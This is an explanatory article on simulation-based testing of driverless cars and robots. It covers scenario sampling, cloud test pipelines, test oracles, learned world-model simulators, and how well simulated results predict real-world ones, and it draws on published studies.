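27,000 s ÷ 100 machines = 270 s = 4.5 minutes

Now the engineer adds two parameters with ten values each, the duration of the lane change and the density of the rain. The number of runs rises to 90,000, which would take 750 hours in sequence or 7.5 hours on the same 100 machines. Every further parameter with ten values multiplies the number of runs by ten.

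These figures assume that the simulator keeps up with real time. Ito and Azumi ran the AWSIM simulator with the driving software Autoware on a powerful desktop computer, and it ran at 0.38 times real-time speed with one other vehicle and 0.20 times with sixteen. At the slower speed, the 900 runs would take 37.5 hours one after another. They also restarted both programs between scenarios and considered this a bigger obstacle than the computation. Generating each scenario took less than a tenth of a second.

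### Searching for failures

Adaptive sampling reduces the number of runs needed by using earlier results to choose the next scenario. This requires a score for how close each run came to a failure. A common score is the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. For a 20-metre gap and a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the time to collision is 3.3 seconds.

Bayesian optimisation is one such method. The engineer first runs a few scenarios spread across the ranges. A statistical model fitted to their scores then predicts the score of every untested combination of values and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A selection rule picks the next scenario, either where the predicted result is bad or where the prediction is most uncertain. The engineer runs that scenario, updates the model and repeats.

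Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, tested Bayesian optimisation on a program that plans how a car overtakes a slower one. They first ran a complete grid of 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 scenarios, varying the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. In 56 scenarios the car left the road, and in 52 the planner found no solution at the start. Bayesian optimisation typically found a first example of each kind of failure in fewer than 100 runs. It needed about as many runs with six parameters and a grid of 19,800 scenarios.

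That is far fewer runs than the grid needed, but the researchers did not compare the method with random picks. On the smaller grid, about one scenario in 24 ended off the road and one in 26 had no solution, so random picks would find at least one of each in about 37 runs on average. The experiment therefore does not show that the search beats chance. The search's advantage should be larger when failures are much rarer.

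The search can also miss failures. In one set-up, the researchers scored each run by how far the car strayed sideways and used a greedy rule that favours scenarios close to the worst one found so far. In 5 of 10 searches, this rule failed to find both kinds of failure within 150 runs. If the planner had no solution, the car never moved, and the run looked harmless because its score stayed at the starting value of 1.75 metres, well below the 3.5 metres that counted as leaving the road. A rule that explores more widely found both kinds. In the six-parameter case, even that rule once needed 472 runs to find a planner failure, and the researchers improved the search by alternating between two scores.

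Restricting the scenarios by hand has a similar effect. Ito and Azumi placed a second vehicle at random on the approach to a blind intersection and got an edge case in 10 of 25 runs. When they used Scenic to keep it near the intersection and release it as the automated car arrived, they got an edge case in 20 of 25. In all 20, the two vehicles crossed the same point less than two seconds apart. The unrestricted runs gave a wider mix of edge cases, including some with a short time to collision.

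For the same reason, the share of runs that fail in a search is not the failure rate on the road. Suppose close cut-ins make up 1% of real cut-ins but half of the test runs, and 10 of 100 runs fail, all of them close cut-ins. Each close run must then count as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a run, which lowers the estimated failure rate from 10% to 0.2%. Engineers can make this correction, called importance weighting, only if they know how common close cut-ins are on real roads.

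### Following a run through the cloud

After changing a driverless car's braking code or a robot's navigation code, an engineer wants to know what has become worse. An automatic build step packs the new program, with its libraries and settings, into a fixed container image, so every machine that runs the image runs the same software. Otherwise, small differences between operating systems or device drivers can change results. Ito, Iwakami and colleagues (2026), in *BA-TRACE*, go further and clone an entire cloud machine's image for every test.

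The test system then needs a list of jobs and machines to run them. *ROBOVAST* (Pasch, Wiest and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system for this and demonstrates it on TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled indoor robot. The engineer writes one configuration file that lists the floor plans, routes, obstacles, sensor faults and number of repetitions. RoboVAST generates a floor plan, then a reachable route, then obstacles along the route. If an obstacle does not fit, RoboVAST rejects the scenario before the run, so the bad scenario is not counted as a robot failure.

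RoboVAST uploads the finished configurations to cloud storage and creates one job for each repetition of each configuration. Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, starts the jobs, and an add-on called Kueue holds them back until enough processors are free. Each job downloads its configuration, runs the scenario and uploads the results. In the demonstration, each run used two processors for the simulator, two for the navigation software and one for managing the scenario.

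The researchers ran 5,480 configurations 20 times each, or 109,600 runs, in about 7 hours on up to 1,920 processors. The simulated robots were active for 1,800 hours and travelled 1,873 kilometres. The researchers saved 737 gigabytes of results, even without keeping laser scans or camera images.

A log is most useful if engineers can connect an event on the simulated road with what happened inside the software. This is difficult when a car combines software from different sources. In Ito and colleagues' test, most of the driving software was Autoware, which passes messages through ROS 2, while object detection ran on AUTOSAR Adaptive Platform, a software foundation for production cars. The researchers added time stamps and matching identifiers at the program that translated messages between the two, so they could follow a laser scan through to the braking command.

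Their scenario was a harsh version of the cut-in, in which a car overtakes, pulls in and immediately stops. Passing the bulky laser data to the object detector took 7.62 milliseconds on average, and passing back its result took 0.59. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 23 centimetres in 7.62 milliseconds. The simulator and driving software ran on one cloud machine, which kept network delays out of the measurements but also left out the delays between separate computers in a real car. The researchers report 100% "coverage", meaning that every expected link between programs appeared in the trace. They state that this figure does not measure how many situations the test covered or whether the car is safe.

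**Test oracle.** A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a run passed. For the cut-in, a "no collision" rule would fail some runs in which braking cannot prevent a crash. A car closing on another at v metres per second needs at least v²/(2μg) metres to match its speed by braking, where μ is the road friction and g is 9.81. At 12 metres per second and a friction of 0.3, that is about 24 metres. In 8 of the 180 cut-in scenarios, the gap is too short even for a car that brakes perfectly from the first instant. Unless the car can swerve, the 40 runs of these scenarios, out of 900 in total, will fail with any software, so the oracle has to exclude them or judge them differently, for example by the speed at impact.

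RoboVAST's demonstration shows how much a pass rate depends on the oracle. In one set of runs, which tested how closely the robot followed the best route, 98% passed, but the permitted deviation grew with the length of the route, to roughly 4 metres on a 20-metre route. In another set, which tested safety, 61% passed. A run failed if the robot came too close to an obstacle, and the test treated each box as a circle through its corners. A robot could therefore fail while about 20 centimetres from the flat side of one of the largest boxes.

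Pass rates also depend on how runs without a verdict are counted. Pasch and colleagues excluded start-up failures because they do not concern the navigation software. They reported 89,739 verdicts, about 19,900 fewer than the number of planned runs. If all the missing safety runs counted as failures, the safety pass rate would fall from 61% to 42%. Start-up failures may well come from the test system, but they can also come from a genuine fault in the robot's software, so somebody has to check.

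To compare a new release with the last one, engineers run the same scenarios on both and look for differences. According to Pasch and colleagues, a success rate measured over 20 repetitions can be off by as much as 22 percentage points either way. Twenty repetitions are therefore enough to distinguish a scenario that nearly always fails from one that nearly always passes. But if the old release passed 18 times out of 20 and the new one 15 times, chance could easily explain the drop. A check that wrongly flags an unchanged scenario one time in 20 would flag about 270 of 5,480 unchanged scenarios, so engineers rerun the flagged scenarios before they blame the new code.

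Engineers then triage the failures by likely cause, which may be the software, the simulator, the oracle or the test system. Repeated runs help here too, because an engineer can replay a failure at will if it happens every time. In RoboVAST's safety runs, 94% of the failures came from configurations that failed every time, mostly ones with many obstacles or a moving obstacle. In the runs with noisy or missing sensor data, only a third of the failures came from such configurations. The researchers also marked on the floor plans where failed runs ended. The marks clustered at corners, at doorways and near walls, and not simply because robots passed there most often.

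A **release gate** is a set of conditions that test results must meet before the software moves to the next stage. For the cut-in, it might require no collision in any scenario where one is avoidable, and no scenario with a clearly worse result than in the last release. Software that passes may go on to tests on real electronics or a proving ground. Passing in simulation does not by itself establish how the physical machine will behave.

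### Who provides the machines

Amazon Web Services (AWS) launched RoboMaker in 2018 to let robot developers run the Gazebo simulator in the cloud and create thousands of randomised environments, and shut it down on 10 September 2025. Crowe (2025), in *AWS RoboMaker shuts down after failing to gain traction*, cites anonymous sources who said AWS built it essentially for iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaners have to cope with many different homes. One source said that most companies need only a few environments, and several said that Amazon's own robotics division never used the service. This suggests that running scenarios by the thousand is worthwhile mainly for machines that work in very varied surroundings, such as homes or public roads.

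AWS now directs former users to AWS Batch, a general service for running large numbers of jobs. One job can contain several containers, so the simulator, the robot's software and the logging program can each have their own, and a developer can replace one without rebuilding the others. According to AWS, the mining company Boliden uses Batch to run dozens of scenarios with autonomous trucks at the same time.

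Many newer systems, including RoboVAST, are built on Kubernetes. OSMO, an open-source program from NVIDIA, takes a single file that describes a chain of work, from generating data and training a policy to simulated and hardware-in-the-loop tests, and distributes the steps over machines in the cloud or in the developer's own building. It runs simulators such as Isaac Sim, but it does not install the finished software on production robots. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces open physical AI data factory blueprint for robots and more*, the robotics company Skild AI and Uber use a larger NVIDIA package that includes OSMO. Most of this information comes from the vendors, so it is better evidence of which tools are available than of which ones most developers use.

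### How practitioners decide when to stop

Published descriptions of test systems explain how to run many tests but seldom how a company decides it has run enough. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries, for about an hour each. Six of the companies are manufacturers with more than 10,000 employees. The researchers recruited seven of the nine people through their own contacts and relied on interviewees' accounts of their work without observing it, so the study is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is.

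The interviewees plan tests around the function they are testing and the evidence they need, and none described a fixed sequence. Parking and motorway driving, for example, need different scenarios and criteria. The evidence they need determines how far they can rely on simulation. Plans also depend on the data already collected and on how mature the software is.

The interviewees combine several criteria to decide when to stop testing. They compare results with preset requirements and look at collision rates, success rates and scenario coverage. Two, at a Swedish manufacturer and a British technology company, also wait until the car has behaved as expected over enough mileage, and the British company releases its software in phases with mileage targets. The head of a small Japanese company treats certification scenarios as a minimum and human driving statistics as the higher standard. Some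 rely on experience when the numbers are unclear, and a system tester and a product engineer, both in China, said time and resources affect how much testing they do.

Song and colleagues counted 13 limits on confidence in the results and put them into four groups.

| Area | Limits | Remedies the interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Incomplete coverage; unrealistic generated scenarios; databases less varied than real traffic | Keep adding road data and generated scenarios |
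| Fidelity | Differences between simulation and reality; perception that is hard to test; trained models that behave differently on the car's own computer | More realistic simulation; adapting the model to the car's computer and testing it again |
| Running tests | Unstable systems; failures that do not recur; logs that are hard to retrieve; too little time and equipment | Uploading logs to the cloud; no general remedy for failures that do not recur |
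| Deciding | No clear meaning of "safe enough"; weak safety arguments for learned software; few public benchmarks | Shared standards and benchmarks; no generally effective remedy for the other two |

Song and colleagues propose checks that results should pass before a release, including checks on the quality of the scenarios and whether the simulator suits the purpose. If the evidence falls short, a company could run more tests, redesign the system or release it only for restricted conditions. The researchers have not yet tried the proposal in an industrial project.

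According to Song and colleagues, the most fundamental problem is deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, and producing more of it does not settle that. Coverage is an example. The interviewees can keep adding scenarios but reported no established way to tell when they have enough. RoboVAST computes coverage as

coverage = (concrete scenarios run ÷ valid scenarios in the test space) × 100%

By this formula, the 180 cut-in scenarios cover 100% of their grid. If the engineer had specified gaps in steps of 2.5 metres instead of 5, the grid would contain 342 scenarios, and the same 180 tests of the same car would cover 53% of it. A finer grid would still not include a motorcycle cutting in between lanes, because vehicle type is not a parameter.

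## Can a simulator learned from recorded data be trusted?

The simulators described so far compute motion from equations and draw surroundings that people designed. Developers can also play back a recording of the real world, rebuild the recorded place in three dimensions, or train a neural network on recordings to generate what a machine would sense next. These methods differ in how far the machine can depart from the recording and in how much of the simulated world is based on measurements.

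| Method | What it copies from reality | Where it starts to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | The sensor data and every road user's path | Nowhere, but the recording stops fitting once the vehicle acts differently |
| Neural reconstruction | The shape and appearance of one recorded scene | In views that the recording vehicle never had |
| World model | Patterns from many recordings, often with one real image as a start | From the first generated frame |

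### Replaying a log

In log replay, a simulator feeds recorded sensor data to the driving software. The other road users follow their recorded paths, so a collision in a replay may be a false alarm. Changing lanes one second earlier than in the recording is enough to invalidate the test, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), considers replay alone insufficient for this reason.

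Replaying recorded traffic still works when the new software drives almost as the old software did, and it keeps the traffic the same in every run. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto therefore uses replayed traffic for its standard benchmarks, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, which engineers from both companies wrote. Li Auto adds simulated drivers that react, some following rules and some learned from data, mainly for situations such as cut-ins and emergency braking.

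### Rebuilding the scene

Neural reconstruction lets the vehicle leave its recorded path. A program builds a three-dimensional model of the street from the recorded images and lidar points, and a simulator draws that model from wherever the car now is. The usual method, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, the simulator blends the blobs along the line of sight, starting with the nearest:

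C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

Here c is a blob's colour and α its opacity. If the nearest blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the next one 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the pixel's colour. The program compares the drawn images with the recorded ones and adjusts the blobs until they match.

Li Auto's engineers put vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signals, the road and the background in separate layers, so that they can move or remove a car without leaving a hole in the reconstructed street. On a test recording with six cameras, NVIDIA's software reconstructs one scene every 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

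The recording contains only what the cameras saw, from the angles at which they saw it. If the simulated car moves three metres to the left, roughly one lane, the rendered road surface can break up and partly hidden vehicles can blur. Developers fill the gaps with assumptions, for example that a road is nearly flat. Li Auto also uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to generate parts of cars and pedestrians that no camera recorded, so the driving software reacts to details that nobody measured.

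A simulated image can look more realistic without being a better test. NVIDIA's image generator Harmonizer removes visible faults from reconstructed scenes. NVIDIA's engineers report that the scenes look obviously better, but that Harmonizer usually lowers measured image quality and the scores of perception software. They suspect that the cameras that supplied Harmonizer's training images differ from those on the customer's car, and say that further training on at least 3,000 image pairs from the customer's cameras can fix the problem.

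There is no photograph to compare with a view that no camera ever had, so Li Auto also tests how its driving software behaves. Its engineers let the software control the car inside the reconstructed scene and compare the resulting path with the real one. A large difference suggests that the reconstruction has changed how the software drives. They also often keep the car on its recorded path until just before the critical moment and then hand over control, so the software starts from views close to the originals.

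### Generating the scene

A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what happens next, and it serves as a simulator. For driving, it generates camera images, and sometimes lidar points, in response to the vehicle's actions.

NVIDIA's OmniDreams, trained on 21,000 hours of driving, is one of the best-documented learned simulators. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026) start it with one real camera image, a text description of conditions such as weather, and a map with lanes and boxes for the other road users. OmniDreams generates about half a second of video, the driving software chooses an action, and a separate program, AlpaSim, updates the positions of the car and the boxes before the cycle repeats. OmniDreams therefore generates a lorry's appearance, but AlpaSim determines its position. The researchers also trained a version with some of the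 boxes missing, so that it could animate an unusual animal pasted into the first image. This version also has to generate the animal's movements.

OmniDreams's video becomes less realistic as a run goes on. One measure is the Fréchet video distance, which compares statistical features of generated and real videos and is lower when they are more alike. With the best training method, it rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five. An earlier version reached 409.2. However, OmniDreams copes better than NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec, when the car leaves its recorded path. The two were about equally realistic close to that path, but NuRec's quality fell much faster further away.

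Basant and colleagues also tested whether OmniDreams ranks driving policies correctly. They ran four policies on 501 scenes in OmniDreams and in NuRec and got the same order. They regard this as direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world, but the evidence is weaker than that, because they compared OmniDreams with another simulator and not with real driving. Three of the policies were the same software with four, two and one cameras, and most engineers would have guessed their order. The fourth, which came out best, was built from OmniDreams itself. The researchers also counted an incident only if the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path, so the comparison left out the large departures for which a world model is most useful.

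In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, and generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene with text or by altering the road layout or the car's route, and Waymo has shown simulations of its cars encountering a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant. Waymo trained the model to turn what it had learned from ordinary video into the lidar data that Waymo's sensors would record. The lidar it generates for an elephant is hard to check because there are few real recordings to compare it with.

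The London company Wayve has developed a series of models called GAIA. *GAIA-2* (2025) describes a model that can be controlled with both structured scene descriptions and internal signals from Wayve's driving software. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says that simulated tests with GAIA-2's successor, GAIA-3, closely mirror real driving and that the rejection rate of its synthetic tests has fallen fivefold. EVMagz reports that the comparison with real driving is based on early internal tests.

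Baidu's model Apollo World, presented in November 2026, generates camera and lidar data and simulates other road users who make their own decisions. In one demonstration, a neighbouring car merges if the robotaxi takes an elevated road but may stop and wait if the robotaxi stays at street level, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *AI开始教AI开车！无人驾驶的下一场竞赛，在虚拟世界打响* (2026). Engineers can make these road users more aggressive or more cautious. Baidu requires a driving world model to respond to actions and interact with the vehicle, but considers physical accuracy, such as longer braking distances in rain, a bonus.

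### What simulated mileage does not measure

Companies often describe their simulation programmes by distance. Waymo reported "billions of miles" in February 2026 and "tens of billions" in August, but its wording does not make clear whether the later figure is a weekly amount or a total. 机器之心 cites unnamed industry analysts who estimate that Apollo World can cover 100,000 kilometres a day. By comparison, Baidu says that each new version of its driving model needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road tests with a safety operator before it carries passengers.

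Apollo World could cover that distance in a week, but simulated and real kilometres are not equivalent. Simulated mileage does not show how varied the situations were, how often the software failed, or whether a real car would have behaved the same way. Waymo's totals also don't separate miles driven in its new world model from those driven in simpler simulators. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement.

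No person could review billions of miles of driving, so Waymo uses an AI model called the Critic to find bad driving in simulation and on the road. The Critic is a learned test oracle, so its errors can hide a failure even if the simulated scene is perfect. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

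### The ANYmal audit and model exploitation

Some learned simulators replace the physics of the machine itself. The Robotic World Model (RWM), a neural network, does this for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. It takes the robot's last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the next state, 45 numbers that describe the body's movement and tilt and each joint's angle, speed and torque. RWM's developers trained walking policies inside these predictions instead of in a physics engine.

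In November 2026, Singh, an independent researcher, published a detailed check of this system in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*. Singh rebuilt the network from the published code and confirmed that it gave exactly the same outputs. Singh then trained new copies on the only data file the developers had released, which contains 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground.

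A learned simulator has to run on its own predictions. If f is the network, s a state and a the commands, then leaving out the earlier history

s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), s₃ = f(s₂, a₂) …

so an error in s₁ affects everything after it. Policy training used runs of 100 steps, or two seconds. Singh compared copies trained to predict one step from recorded states with copies trained on eight steps of their own predictions. The one-step copies were about 10% more accurate one step ahead, but their errors were twice as large after 100 steps and five times as large after 368. A developer who checked only the next step would have chosen the wrong copy.

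Even the better copies produced policies that failed outside them. The copies were accurate on recordings that Singh had kept out of their training, and the policies trained inside three of them scored between 3.79 and 5.13 there, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the developers' original network. Singh then ran the policies in a model of the robot built by hand in the MuJoCo physics engine. In a check of this model, the developers' own finished policy had fallen in 1 of 80 episodes. The policy from the original network fell in 10% of its episodes, while the three from the copies fell in all 80.

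The rebuilt networks had predicted almost none of this. At most one of the 512 episodes simulated inside them (0.2%) ended in a fall. They missed the falls because none of the 10,000 recorded rows contains one, so the separate part of the network that predicts when an episode ends had no example to learn from. Even when Singh gave the networks the true history just before a fall in MuJoCo, they predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in only 0 to 12% of cases.

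Researchers call this problem model exploitation. In the notation used earlier for the performance gap, a policy's simulated score is its real score plus an error:

J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

Training raises the left-hand side, either by making the policy better or by finding behaviour that the simulator scores too generously. In Singh's experiment, the failed policies moved into states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy. The recordings contained no information about what happens there, so an accurate score on recordings did not limit e. Testing a finished policy is less exposed to this problem than training, because it doesn't search for behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. But driving developers now train in such simulators too. NVIDIA's AlpaGym, for example, trains driving policies on runs in AlpaSim.

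A common defence is to lower the score where the simulator is uncertain. A later version of RWM used five predictors and subtracted a penalty when they disagreed. Singh found that their disagreement ranked errors well but greatly understated their size. After 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes lay within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate. The penalty can also create a new loophole. In a simulator that Singh trained from scratch on 6 million steps from MuJoCo, a policy learned to end each simulated episode almost at once, because the penalty for continuing outweighed the reward for walking.

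Greater accuracy did not reliably help either. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' original network and trained each slightly further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted the robot's behavior better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies. Ranking the simulators by how well the developers' proven policy walked inside them was a better guide to the quality of the policies they produced, with a correlation of about 0.8. This test may only have measured how much each copy had changed from the original network, because all 19 simulators compared came from it.

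The audit covers one robot and one gait, entirely in simulation. Singh had 0.13% as much training data as RWM's developers report using, and attributes part of the failure with 6 million steps to two design mistakes. The audit is therefore strong evidence that a simulator can be accurate on recordings and still be useless, but weak evidence that learned simulators fail in general. The original network did produce policies that walked, although unsteadily.

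### SC3-Eval and the kinds of failure

A simulator can correctly predict how often a policy succeeds and still be wrong about why it fails. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested this with a real robot arm that cleared a table, putting utensils in a bin and rubbish in a can. They trained a world model on 381 hours of recordings of this task. They then ran seven versions of a policy on the real robot, each from 36 or 37 starting arrangements, and repeated every run from the same arrangement inside the world model, where the policy acted on generated images from three cameras. Human raters, who did not know which videos were real, judged whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and placed it correctly.

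The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.984 on the task in the training data and 0.870 on a new task, in which the robot had to swap the two destinations. These correlations overstate the simulator's accuracy, because each one combines three criteria of very different difficulty. On the familiar task, the real robot followed the instruction for 45 to 96% of objects, depending on the policy, but placed only 1 to 35% correctly. A simulator would achieve a fair correlation merely by making placing harder than following instructions.

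The researchers sorted the real runs by the first thing that went wrong in each and counted how often the matching simulated run had the same outcome.

| Outcome on the real robot | Same outcome in SC3-Eval | Same outcome in three other video models |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow the instruction | 61% | 47–57% |
| Did not lift the object | 80% | 53–71% |
| Did not place the object | 31% | 11–25% |
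| No failure | 53% | 12–35% |
| Average of the four | 56% | 36–45% |

SC3-Eval reproduces the type of failure seen on the real robot more often than its rivals do, but not reliably. Nearly half of the runs that succeeded on the real robot failed in the world model. Failures to place an object, which come late in a run after errors have had time to build up, usually became a different outcome in the world model. The rival model Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had a correlation of 0.897 on the familiar task but matched only 38% of outcomes, so a high correlation does not guarantee that a model reproduces the right failures. The 56% figure is also hard to judge, because two real runs from the same start can end differently and SC3-Eval did not measure how often they do.

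SC3-Eval checks for its own drift by using the same network to estimate the robot's action from the generated images. If the estimate differs too much from the action the policy commanded, the program stops the run. This ended about 5% of runs and raised the overall correlation from 0.871 to 0.929. A stricter limit stopped about 10% of runs and lowered the correlation on the familiar task from 0.984 to 0.941, probably because it cut off runs the model would have continued correctly.

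### The case for learned worlds

Learned simulators let developers test events that they cannot safely stage. Waymo's approach, for example, can test a car's response to a tornado before it encounters one on the road. But the ANYmal audit shows that a network may badly misjudge events missing from its training data. Broad training on video may help a simulator much more with how an elephant looks than with how hard a tyre grips a flooded road. A simulated elephant is therefore a better test of whether the car detects the animal than of what would happen in a collision.

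Images from a learned simulator are closer to what a real camera records. Hand-built scenes need artists and often look artificial, whereas a reconstruction starts from the actual street. A learned simulator also avoids the contact errors of physics engines, but it can make its own, which are harder to trace because no line of code computes the force.

Reconstructing a new scene takes minutes of computing instead of days of manual work, and OmniDreams needs only an image and a map to create one. Each simulated second, however, can take more computing. NVIDIA needs 16 graphics processors to generate four camera views at 105 frames per second each, while its reconstruction software draws 100 frames per second on one processor. SC3-Eval runs slower than the real robot, taking 2.3 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement, and its developers have tested it only on tasks of about 20 seconds.

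A team can reduce the risk by checking a learned simulator with a policy whose behaviour it already knows, as Singh did with the developers' walking policy and Li Auto does with recorded drives. This only works if such a policy exists, and a new policy may still behave in ways the old one never did.

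## How well does a simulated result predict a physical one?

Engineers find out how far to trust a simulator by running the same tests in simulation and on the machine and comparing the results. What counts as a match depends on the decision the results will inform. An engineer tuning a joint needs the simulated arm to move as the real one does. A team choosing between five policies only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. A team about to put a car on the road needs the real car to pass the tests that the simulated car passes.

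| Claim | Measure | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| The machine follows the same path | Tracking error | Tuning a controller |
| The better system scores better in both worlds | Correlation and ranking errors | Choosing between policies or software versions |
| Each test has the same outcome | Table of passes and failures | Deciding on a release |

A simulator can meet one of these standards and miss another. If a simulated car stops 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian but the real car travels 15 centimetres farther and hits them, the simulator has predicted the car's path almost exactly but got the test result wrong.

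### The same path

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot-arm policies that other researchers had trained on real recordings. They first made the simulated arm move like the real one. They replayed recorded commands in the simulator in open loop and compared the gripper's positions. If x is the real position and x′ the simulated one at each of T moments,

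position error = (1/T) Σ |x − x′|

They added a similar average for the gripper's rotation, then searched for the joint stiffness and damping that gave the lowest total. With the real controller's values, the simulated gripper had missed a can that the real one picked up, but with the fitted values it grasped the can.

Better tracking also made the simulator better at ranking policies. On the can task, three settings had total errors of 0.131, 0.267 and 0.432, and their ranking errors rose in the same order. This comparison covers only one task, and an open-loop replay cannot show how a policy would respond to small deviations.

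### The same ranking

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues argued that researchers should judge a simulator mainly by whether the methods that do better in simulation also do better in reality. They measured this with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, 0 if the two have no linear relation, and −1 if real scores fall in a straight line as simulated ones rise.

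Their test used nine navigation policies and LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres with cardboard obstacles. They scanned three arrangements of the room in 3D and chose five routes through each. Every policy ran each route three times in the real room and three times in simulation. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, and the 405 simulated runs took less than a minute.

The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18 with the simulator settings of a 2019 public competition. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while the real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulator let a robot that hit a wall slide along it. The policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding, but the real robot stopped when it touched something.

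The researchers then tried 22 settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best setting, without sliding or noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. On a second score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the setting using the same nine policies and the same room they reported the improvement on. The chosen setting also had zero noise, although real robots always move with some. The researchers suggest that their noise model did not match the robot. Removing the sliding is physically justified whatever the correlation, but choosing zero noise is not, and that choice might not hold for other policies.

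Li and colleagues point out that correlation is also unreliable when all the policies are about equally good, because a little luck in the real trials can change it drastically. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of scores, does not help, because it counts a swap of two nearly equal policies the same as a swap of a good one and a bad one. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure is the average of each policy's largest violation.

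Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 75% and 30% of real attempts. If the simulator swaps the top two, the mean maximum rank violation is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, the violation is (0 + 0.45 + 0.45) ÷ 3 = 0.30. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases.

None of these measures shows whether the simulator is too easy. If policies with real success rates of 40%, 50% and 60% score 80%, 90% and 100% in simulation, the correlation is 1 and there are no ranking errors. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a video-based evaluator for surgical robots, also uses the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. In this example, it would be 40 percentage points.

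### Why the same simulator can score 0.92 and 0.40

On three tasks for a Google robot, SIMPLER's simulated success rates had an average correlation of 0.924 with real ones and an average rank violation of 0.056 (lower is better). The usual simpler alternative, measuring how closely a policy's actions match recorded ones, scored 0.308 and 0.375. But three of the six policies compared were the same policy after different amounts of training, including one that had barely begun, and policies that differ so much are easy to rank. SIMPLER was less accurate at predicting absolute success rates. On the drawer tasks, simulated and real rates differed by about 14 percentage points even with the researchers' best images.

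The researchers combined a photograph of the real background with simulated objects recoloured to match the real ones. Matching only part of the scene did not always help. With the photograph and a matched drawer but an unmatched robot, the rank violation on the drawer tasks was 0.142, worse than the 0.087 without any matching. With everything matched, it was 0.050. The researchers suspect that the policies perform poorly when the parts of a scene do not look alike.

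They also used the simulator to make a prediction, then tested it on the robot. In simulation, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one set of matched colours. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the arm's colours. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. This is better evidence than a correlation computed afterwards, because the real result could have contradicted the prediction.

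SIMPLER did worse in later comparisons. *AutoEval* (2025) found that it tracked human-run tests of a robot arm less well than an automated system that tests policies on a real arm, which the researchers had built themselves. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) made a more detailed comparison. It tested five vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks in three simulated benchmarks and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts in all. The researchers also varied the lighting and image quality, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction, and the objects themselves.

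| Benchmark | Average correlation | Average rank violation | Most damaging change in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 | Unfamiliar objects |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 | Object layout |
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 | Object layout (no test with unfamiliar objects) |

On the real arm, unfamiliar objects lowered performance the most, followed by changes in layout. Only REALM reproduced this pattern. The averages also hide large differences between types of change. VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies matched the real one exactly when the wording changed, but was uncorrelated with it (Spearman correlation of 0) when the images changed.

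These figures are uncertain because they are based on only five policies. Ranking five policies at random would give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7, REALM's average, about 12% of the time. Each real success rate also comes from at most 45 attempts per policy and type of change, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. REALM's lead over SIMPLER is plausible, but the experiment does not establish its exact size.

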